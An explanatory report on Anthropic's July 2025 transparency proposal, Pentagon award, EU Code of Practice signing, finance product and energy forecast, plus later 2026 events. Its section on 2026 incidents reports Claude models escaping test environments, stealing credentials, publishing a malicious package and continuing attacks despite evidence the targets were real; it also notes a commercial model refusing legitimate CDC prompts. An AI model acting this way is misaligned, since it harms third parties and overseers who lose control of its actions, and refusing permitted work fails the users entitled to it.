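# Anthropic in July 2025: the transparency framework, the Pentagon award and the EU code

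## What did Anthropic announce in July 2025, and what were its finance product and energy report for?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, founded it in 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2025 the company took positions on AI law in the United States and Europe, accepted military work, launched a product for banks and investors, and told US policymakers how much electricity it expected AI to need. Researchers in its Fellows program also reported an unexpected way that one model can pass traits to another.

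### The company in mid-2025

Anthropic's newest models in July 2025 were Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Both were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable general AI models of their time and very expensive to train. Anthropic sold access to them through a chat application, a version for companies (Claude for Enterprise), a programming tool (Claude Code) and an interface that let other firms build Claude into their own software.

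Anthropic was growing very fast and losing a lot of money. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which describes the company's later filing for a stock market listing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) used the same filing to report an operating loss of $2.1 billion for those six months. Investors put in $3.5 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion (Anthropic, 2025), and $13 billion in September at a valuation of $183 billion. When it announced the September round, Anthropic (2025) put its run-rate revenue, which is current sales extrapolated to a full year, at about $1 billion in January and over $5 billion in August.

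Anthropic presents itself as a company with a safety mission, and its legal form reflects this. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board.

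The mission exists because developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line, so the result can surprise them. They train the model on a huge body of data and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Developers test for misalignment and for dangerous knowledge, and summarise the tests, results and safeguards in a public document called a system card.

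### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published rules for how it would respond to a bad test result in September 2023. Version 2.2 of those rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was in force that July. It paired levels of ability with levels of protection. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These were strong barriers against misuse, and security good enough to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic needed the same security, plus a written case that the company had found and reduced the risks from misaligned goals.

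Anthropic had to test a model fully after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. If testers could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic had to treat it as above the threshold. It did this with Opus 4, which it released under ASL-3 in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 protections* records that Anthropic had not determined that the model required that level. Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower ASL-2, according to Anthropic's system card for both models.

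If safeguards were not ready, the policy also required Anthropic to use stopgap measures first. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would pause training anything equally capable until ASL-3 security was in place. These are serious promises, but Anthropic judged its own compliance. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and then informed the board and the Trust. Anthropic could also rewrite the terms. Version 2.2 took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4, and its one change, which Anthropic called minor, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

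### The month's announcements

| July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | Anthropic proposes a transparency framework, a law that would make the largest developers publish how they handle severe risks |
| 14 | Anthropic announces an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) |
| 15 | Anthropic launches Claude for Financial Services |
| 15 | Dario Amodei attends an energy summit in Pittsburgh; Anthropic gives $2 million to Carnegie Mellon University |
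| 20–22 | Fellows program researchers and colleagues release the subliminal learning paper, on traits that pass between models through seemingly unrelated data |
| 21 | Anthropic publishes *Build AI in America*, its energy report |
| 21 | Anthropic says it will sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |

Two outside events explain some of these dates. On 1 July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed moratorium that would have kept states from enforcing most state AI laws for years. The vote left states free to legislate, and six days later Anthropic published its view of what a good law would contain. In Europe, new duties for providers of general-purpose AI models were to apply from 2 August. The European Commission released the code, a voluntary way to show compliance, only on 10 July, so developers had about three weeks to decide whether to use it.

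### Claude for Financial Services

Banks and investment firms pay a lot of people to pull figures out of filings and databases and turn them into spreadsheets and memos. Anthropic launched its finance product so that Claude could do some of that work. The package in Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2025) consisted largely of products the company already sold: the Claude 4 models, plus Claude for Enterprise and Claude Code with higher usage limits. Anthropic added ready-made connectors to financial data and help with installation.

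The connectors matter most because a model on its own can draw only on its training data, which doesn't include yesterday's share price or the contents of a bank's private files. A connector lets the model request this information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for linking models to outside tools and data. For example, if an analyst asks Claude to compare a retailer's profit margins with those of its rivals, Claude requests the figures from a data provider through the connector and uses them to write its answer.

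Some connectors reached licensed market data: share prices and analysts' estimates from FactSet, earnings-call transcripts from S&P Global, records of private companies from PitchBook. Others reached the firm's own material in storage services such as Snowflake, Databricks and Box. Anthropic said that by default it would not train its generative models on customers' data. (The launch list may once have been longer, since Anthropic edited the page in April 2026 to remove a partner it did not name.)

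Anthropic also promised that every claim in an answer would link to its source, so an analyst who doubts a revenue figure can check it against the filing. The links are a good defence against invented numbers, a well-known fault of language models. They help much less when every input is right and the mistake is in a formula, the choice of rivals for comparison, or something Claude left out.

How good was it? The evidence in the announcement came from several hands:

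| Figure or statement | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 models beat other frontier models as financial research agents | Finance Agent benchmark of Vals AI, an independent tester; Anthropic gave no scores |
| 5 of 7 levels passed in the Financial Modeling World Cup; 83% accuracy on complex Excel tasks | An Excel agent that FundamentalLabs built on Opus 4; Anthropic named no outside scorer |
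| Review of insurance business more than five times faster; data accuracy up from 75% to over 90% | The chief executive of AIG, an insurer, on "early rollouts" |
| Work with "the precision of a junior analyst" | A technology chief at Bridgewater, an investment firm; no measurement |

Only the first row rests on an independent test. The AIG and Bridgewater statements describe the firms' earlier work with Claude (Bridgewater's began in 2023), not the new package. An accuracy of 83% means roughly one in six complex spreadsheet tasks went wrong, which is a strong reason to have the source links and to keep the analyst.

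Anthropic still won finance customers. In May 2026 it added ten agents for common financial jobs such as building pitchbooks and reviewing valuations, and Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* called the company the dominant AI provider there, with OpenAI trying to catch up. PYMNTS reported that by October Anthropic's customers included the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500. The company's revenue across all industries was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times the figure a year earlier, but that total does not show how much came from finance.

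### The forecast in *Build AI in America*

Anthropic needs more computing power, and therefore more electricity, to sell more of Claude. On the day of the finance launch, Dario Amodei joined President Trump and Senator Dave McCormick at the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit. Anthropic pledged $1 million there for research on using AI to manage the power grid and another $1 million for a program that teaches cybersecurity to school students.

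The fuller statement came the following week, in Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), which has 21 July on its first page. An online energy-policy library lists the report under 24 July, and another edition gives only the month. The 21 July date is the better one because it is the publisher's own, and because Anthropic already described the report as recently published when it commented on the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July.

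The energy report's main forecast was that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts (GW) of electric capacity by 2028. For comparison, the largest American nuclear plants reach about 4 to 4.5 GW. Anthropic based its figure on other organisations' estimates. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had forecast 56 GW for AI in the United States in 2028, excluding cooling. The RAND Corporation had projected 117 GW worldwide, which implies more than 50 GW for the United States, since it accounts for almost half of the world's data centre power use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected 74 to 132 GW for American data centres of all kinds. Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagree and that earlier forecasts had been far lower.

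The report also contains the parts of a second calculation, from the bottom up. Anthropic expected a single training run for a frontier model to use a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It assumed that "a handful" of American companies would each need one, and put the total for training at 20 to 25 GW, which implies four or five companies. Serving models to users, known as inference, would take "roughly as much or more". If inference takes exactly as much, the sums come out like this:

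| Companies | GW per training site | Training | Inference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 GW | 20 GW | 40 GW |
| 5 | 5 | 25 GW | 25 GW | 50 GW |
| 5 | 2 | 10 GW | 10 GW | 20 GW |

So "at least 50" is a little higher than Anthropic's own assumptions support. With four companies, inference would have to use one and a half times as much power as training to reach 50. The total also depends heavily on the size of the training site. A one-year delay in the growth of training runs would leave each company's site at the size Anthropic expected for 2027, and the last row shows that this would cut the total for five companies by more than half.

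The 50 GW forecast is high but not outlandish. If that much equipment ran at full power all year, it would use 438 terawatt-hours (50 GW times 8,760 hours), roughly a tenth of American electricity consumption. The US Department of Energy projects that all data centres will use 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity in 2028, according to Capacity, a trade publication.

By February 2026 Anthropic had loosened its forecast. Its *Covering electricity price increases* kept the 50 GW figure but dropped the year, saying the capacity would be needed "over the next several years". That was a real retreat, because the argument for urgency had rested on the 2028 deadline. Anthropic's spending commitments, however, grew. In November 2025 it announced $50 billion of data centres in Texas, New York and elsewhere, with sites opening through 2026, its first large construction project outside the cloud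 companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). Tully found that by October 2026 it had signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and could not cancel 70% of them by value. These commitments suggest that Anthropic believed its forecast, though they cannot confirm it because they are measured in dollars, not gigawatts.

### What Anthropic wanted Washington to do

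Anthropic compared its forecast with China, which brought more than 400 GW of new generating capacity online in 2024, about ten times what the United States added. The comparison fairly measures how fast each country builds capacity, but it is of little direct use for judging AI. The Chinese figure covers power for every use, and much of it is solar and wind, which produce well below their rated capacity on average.

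Anthropic attributed American delays mostly to approvals. A frontier data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, so one that opens in 2028 needs its permits by 2026, and many permits take years. Anthropic proposed that the government lease land belonging to the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. Projects there would be exempt from state and local zoning, which often causes energy projects to fail. They would need a federal environmental review instead, but the federal government controls the pace of that review and could study the general effects of data centres once, before anyone picked a site.

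Power lines were the next obstacle. Builders completed 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014. Anthropic wanted the Department of Energy to use existing partnership powers to approve lines in place of state regulators, and wanted utilities to cut the wait for a grid connection from four to six years down to two or three. As a last resort, the president could order connections under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence. Transformers and circuit breakers were also scarce, and domestic makers took around three years to deliver them. To address this, Anthropic suggested loan guarantees and a national reserve, which the government would build by promising to buy equipment whenever prices fell below a set level.

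Anthropic said the executive branch could do most of this without new laws from Congress. Much of it also meant bypassing the states, which is a little at odds with Anthropic's transparency proposal from two weeks earlier, since that left room for state law.

### Who pays for the electricity?

Households could end up paying for the AI industry's power, because data centres can raise bills in two ways. They need new lines and substations, and utilities may spread that cost over all their customers. They also add demand, which pushes up the price of power for everybody nearby. Anthropic wrote in July 2025 that developers, not ratepayers, should bear the cost of new transmission, and that more generation would keep prices low. But low prices depended on that generation being built in time, and no company had promised to cover the difference if it came late.

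The objection grew stronger within weeks. Willison's *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers* quotes a September 2025 Bloomberg report that wholesale electricity near data centres cost as much as 267% more than five years earlier. That figure is the worst case, and it does not separate the effect of data centres from other causes. Wholesale prices are also only part of a household bill. These limitations hardly mattered politically. The Decoder's *Anthropic promises to cover consumer electricity costs from new data center construction* describes a New York bill to pause permits for new data centres and a proposal by Senator Chris Van Hollen to make AI companies pay for grid expansion. Microsoft and OpenAI made pledges on electricity costs in January 2026.

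Anthropic followed on 11 February (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, through higher monthly charges on its own electricity. It would also work to bring new generation online to match its demand and, where that was not yet running, would estimate and cover the effect on prices. At times of peak demand, it would cut its consumption. These promises go well beyond the July report because they cover both ways a data centre can raise bills, through grid upgrades and through electricity prices. The estimate is the weak point in the price promise, because nobody can observe what electricity would have cost without a given data centre, and Anthropic said only that it would work out the figure with utilities and outside experts.

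The pledge also applies directly only to data centres that Anthropic develops with partners for its own use. For capacity it leases in existing data centres, the company said it was "exploring further ways" to deal with the effect on prices. This is a large exception, because Anthropic has mostly rented its computing. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, by Tully's account, while it paid $5.6 billion for computing in the second quarter alone.

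## What disclosure rules did Anthropic propose, and what did it accept from the EU?

In mid-2025, American developers of frontier models mostly decided for themselves what to tell the public about severe risks. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntarily and could have withdrawn it. On 7 July it proposed making this kind of disclosure compulsory for the largest developers. Two weeks later it said it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, which requires considerably more.

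### The framework, item by item

Anthropic's announcement, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), came with the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a two-page outline that a legislature could turn into a bill.

The rules would cover companies that develop frontier models. Anthropic suggested identifying these by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, with an exemption for small firms. The outline has no figures, but Anthropic's announcement included examples the company had discussed internally: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research and development or capital spending of around $1 billion a year.

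Suppose a company called Arden earns $20 million a year and spends $1.5 billion on R&D to train a frontier model. Its spending brings it under the rules. Its rival Birch earns $60 million, spends $400 million, and trains a model that does just as well on tests of dangerous abilities, but it is exempt because it falls below both the revenue and spending thresholds. Only Arden would have to tell the public how it checks whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon, although the two models are about equally dangerous. Anthropic accepted this kind of gap to spare start-ups, and said the thresholds should be reviewed periodically. The gap will grow if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

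Before deploying a model, Arden would have to write a Secure Development Framework, a document stating how it assesses and reduces severe risks, and then follow it. The document would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that cause significant harm by acting on their own against the intentions of their developers and users. The list of required risks did not include cyberattacks by people using a model. Arden would also have to name a responsible executive, explain how it can change the document, describe how employees can raise concerns, and keep copies for five years.

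Anthropic left the safety standard to each company. It argued that testing methods go out of date within months, so a government standard would too. The worry is reasonable, but letting companies set their own standards means that Arden could choose a very lax one and fully comply with it.

Arden would then publish the framework on its website, certify that it was complying, and issue a system card with each new model or major new capability. It could redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything whose disclosure would endanger the public or the model's security, as long as it briefly identified and justified each omission. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, though Anthropic did not suggest an amount, and Arden would have 30 days to correct a violation.

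### How a ban on lying protects whistleblowers

Many whistleblower laws protect employees only when they report something illegal. A company that breaks a voluntary safety promise usually hasn't broken any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. Anthropic's solution was to ban false statements about compliance, which would work like this:

1. Arden publishes a framework in which it promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons.
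2. It skips the test for one model and certifies that it followed the framework anyway.
3. The certificate is a false statement about compliance, so Arden has now broken the law.
4. An engineer who reports this to the attorney general is reporting a violation of law, and existing protections against retaliation apply.
5. The attorney general can seek a penalty.

This mechanism has the advantage of needing no new whistleblower statute, but it works only if the company has lied. If Arden never promised the test, the engineer has nothing illegal to report, however reckless the omission. The engineer would have to use Arden's internal process for raising concerns. AIWI, a whistleblower group, points out that a written policy is only one sign of how well such a process works, and wants companies to track measures such as the number of reports and the rate of retaliation.

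The announcement includes no check by an outside auditor and no duty to report accidents, and the full outline does not add either.

### What the EU's code requires

The duties that began in August 2025 come from the EU's AI Act, a binding law. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the three chapters of the voluntary Code, which independent experts wrote.

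The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers. Under the copyright chapter, a company adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under the transparency chapter, it fills in a Model Documentation Form, where it states whether it used synthetic training data (data generated by a model) and describes the models and methods that produced it. The answers are mainly for regulators, who can request them, so the public may never see them.

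The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These companies write a safety framework much like the one Anthropic had proposed. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used mainly this chapter to draft an example framework in which a developer identifies its risks, analyses them, and decides which it can accept. Signatories must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. Anthropic had left both requirements out of its own proposal but accepted them in the EU code.

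Signatories can prove compliance by following the Code, which the European Commission says involves less paperwork and offers more legal certainty than other methods, but they get no immunity. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### Who signed, and why

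In its statement of 21 July 2025, Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, built on Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, and could adapt as the technology changed. It also cited an estimate that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s, though that is more an argument for AI than for the Code. Its example of useful flexibility was the latest change to its own policy, which had narrowed the list of attackers its security had to stop. A critic of flexible rules could have cited the same change.

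Signing the EU code probably required fairly little of Anthropic, because it already published a safety policy and system cards. It was also the normal choice, since OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said three days before Anthropic's statement that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The complaint that a voluntary code should not add to the law has some merit, but Meta still has to obey the Act and must now find its own way to prove that it does. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

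### California's law and the policies that followed

California was the first to turn the idea into binding law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier developers already did.

| | Anthropic's July 2025 proposal | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
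|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Frontier developers above a size threshold, for example $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in R&D or capital spending | Signatories; the safety chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; the main duties start at $500 million in revenue |
| Documents | Secure Development Framework, certification, system cards | Model documentation, copyright policy, safety framework and reports to the AI Office | Public safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model |
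| Incident reports | None | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Civil penalties of no stated size, after 30 days to put things right | None under the Code itself; fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

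SB 53 is similar to Anthropic's proposal but adds incident reporting. Its maximum penalty is tiny for a company with billions in revenue, so the law relies mostly on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's new law. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate, as a voluntary statement of best practice. California can penalise Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework, but not for loosening the voluntary policy.

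Anthropic then loosened the policy in one important respect. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic had promised to pause training if safeguards were not ready, regardless of what its competitors did, and it dropped that promise. It reasoned that it had written the original policy expecting governments to act together as the risks became clear, and they had not. In July 2025 it had argued for a law so that companies could not withdraw voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful. A disclosure law of that kind would not have prevented the 2026 change, because Anthropic withdrew a promise to act rather than a disclosure.

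The new version did improve disclosure. Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports, with outside review of some, and published a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

### Do such rules protect the big companies?

Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency, called Anthropic's proposal a "regulatory moat" around the few companies that already build the most powerful systems. Critics of AI regulation often share this complaint and suspect large developers of wanting rules that only they can afford.

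This seems wrong as stated, because a moat keeps newcomers out by raising their costs, and Anthropic's thresholds exempt newcomers. Birch would pay nothing until it grew. It would then have to write some documents, which is a small expense for a company with $100 million in revenue. Anthropic replied similarly that it wanted to avoid burdening start-ups, and it invited them to comment on the thresholds.

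Anthropic (2026) made a second, much tougher proposal in June 2026. It raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, kept the alternative threshold of $1 billion in R&D spending, and limited the rules to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies this would cover as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

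A better version of the complaint is that the 2025 proposal would have made Anthropic's existing practice the legal standard, requiring almost nothing new of the company. Anthropic said openly that the Secure Development Framework resembled its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The proposal would have given it an advantage over large rivals with weaker policies, but hardly any over start-ups. Whether this is a problem depends on how good Anthropic's practice is.

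### Is disclosure enough without outside checks?

In 2025, Anthropic defended disclosure as an interim step that would let the public compare companies and give lawmakers evidence on whether to go further. By June 2026, the company had largely accepted its critics' view. It wrote in the new proposal that "self-assessment is not enough" and that transparency alone was not sufficient for advanced AI.

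Under this proposal, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. An evaluator with no financial interest in the company would see the unredacted version, question staff, test the most capable models and publish its own review. Developers would report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and global revenue. Anthropic also wanted governments to be able to block or deter the release of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It asked Congress not to override state laws without passing something at least as strong as the proposal. Quartz (2026) reported that, in an accompanying essay, Dario Amodei compared AI to cars, aviation and pharmaceuticals.

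Outside review had by then proved useful. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on some non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

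METR could also check redactions, which an ordinary reader cannot. METR (2026) reviewed five redacted passages in a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it had a reservation about some of the information in one passage.

### The incidents of 2026

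On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

All three cases happened during exercises where a model had to break into a fictional computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave them access.

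- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used stolen credentials to get into a security company.
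- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found the three incidents within a day of starting to look, began notifying the organisations three days after that, and told the public three days later. But a disclosure rule can only make a company publish what it knows. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic did not know about it for months. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything either.

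The July 2025 proposal would not have required a report. More surprisingly, the June 2026 proposal probably wouldn't have either. Anthropic defined a critical safety incident as the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that yields passwords and customer records doesn't seem to fit any of these, and California's definition is similar. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing voluntarily, but rules are meant for companies that wouldn't.

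Anthropic's first account also understated the models' fault. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models appeared to think everything was simulated. It withdrew this in September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic then attributed the incidents partly to misalignment, because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on and were willing to do harm to finish a task. The research model's decision to stop also looked like luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

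The September report added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the original search had missed. Anthropic found it while assembling records to give METR for an outside investigation. This is perhaps the best argument for outside checks, since preparing for one uncovered a break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had meanwhile reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in the institute's own testing. METR's *Updates* page listed no separate report on the Claude incidents as of 5 November.

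Disclosure still helped a lot here. Anthropic looked only because of OpenAI's announcement. It then added monitoring that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and asked outside testers to state in every prompt which systems are off limits.

### Regulators respond

The companies' announcements also gave regulators information they could act on. In October the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Both companies had signed the Code and could face fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

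The case is not straightforward, because the AI Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins might still count as a failure to assess risk. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers dispute that the Act reaches this far. If they are right, the Act does not cover break-ins that happen during testing.

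The White House chose a voluntary route, signing an accord with six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) in September 2026. In October, a government task force told AI developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised minimum standards by 31 January 2027 for controls meant partly to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

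These pledges add a weak form of the outside check that Anthropic's 2025 proposal lacked. They are not binding, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will also hire its own auditor. In June Anthropic warned that companies might seek out the least demanding evaluator, and suggested that governments rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

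## What did the Pentagon award commit each side to, and why did it end in court?

A week after it proposed its transparency framework, Anthropic announced an agreement with the Pentagon to develop military uses of Claude. Within eight months, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, the Pentagon declared the company a national security risk. By the autumn of 2026, two federal courts had ruled on that decision, one in favor of Anthropic and the other in favor of the Pentagon.

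### What the two sides signed

Anthropic described the award of 14 July 2025 as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement" with a $200 million ceiling. This type of agreement lets the Pentagon pay for research and prototypes without following most of the rules for ordinary federal contracts. Those rules impose standard terms on accounting, pricing and the ownership of inventions, terms that deter many technology firms from government work. Here, the two sides negotiate most of these terms themselves. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often award a larger production deal without a new competition.

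The ceiling was the most that the Pentagon could spend over the two years. The Pentagon did not promise to spend any particular amount and would pay only for the work it ordered. Even the full sum, $100 million a year, would have been less than 2% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue that August.

Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling. CDAO (2025) said the four companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision.

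The public learned more in 2026, when a news organisation obtained over 400 pages of contract papers through a freedom of information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes terms common to all four companies, which are much more specific than Anthropic's announcement:

| Anthropic's announcement | The contract papers |
|---|---|
| Working prototypes, fine-tuned on Pentagon data | Prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses from warfighting to logistics |
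| An exchange of technical insights, performance data and feedback | The Pentagon may brief companies on missions, threats and its plans for AI; companies comment on its strategy and brief it on their models |
| Work with defence experts to anticipate hostile uses of AI | Scheduled exercises in which companies forecast the risks of their own coming models |
| No mention | Tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real situations, with the companies' engineers and policy experts |

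The announcement was accurate but gave little indication of how closely the two sides would work together. Anthropic was to supply the military with AI and advise it on adopting the technology. Later versions of the contracts added more work, but the government blacked out the descriptions before releasing them.

### Claude was already on classified networks

Claude was already in use on classified networks before the July award, contrary to a common claim that the award first put it there. Anthropic's own announcement mentioned that Palantir, a defence software company, had built Claude into work on those networks. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. An appeals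 court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) gives the same year.

From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers and supplied through partners' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. So by the time of the dispute the military knew the company well, and Anthropic's restrictions on military use were not new.

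### What the usage policy allowed

Anthropic limits what people do with the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to behave well, it runs software that can detect and sometimes stop harmful use, and it makes customers agree to a usage policy. The training can make a model refuse a legitimate customer. In 2025 the commercial model rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic then worked to fix the problem.

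The usage policy for defence work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Judge Lin called the policy behind these bans "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or block a use that broke the rules. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to search millions of Americans' messages, only the model's training might have stopped the search, and Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told the company.

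### From "all lawful uses" to a blacklisting

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

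US forces' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 added to the distrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts media reports claiming that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael later wrote that an episode of this kind had raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use of Claude.

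Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the other treats it as too valuable to lose. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The government then acted three times in five days:

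- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out.
- About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.
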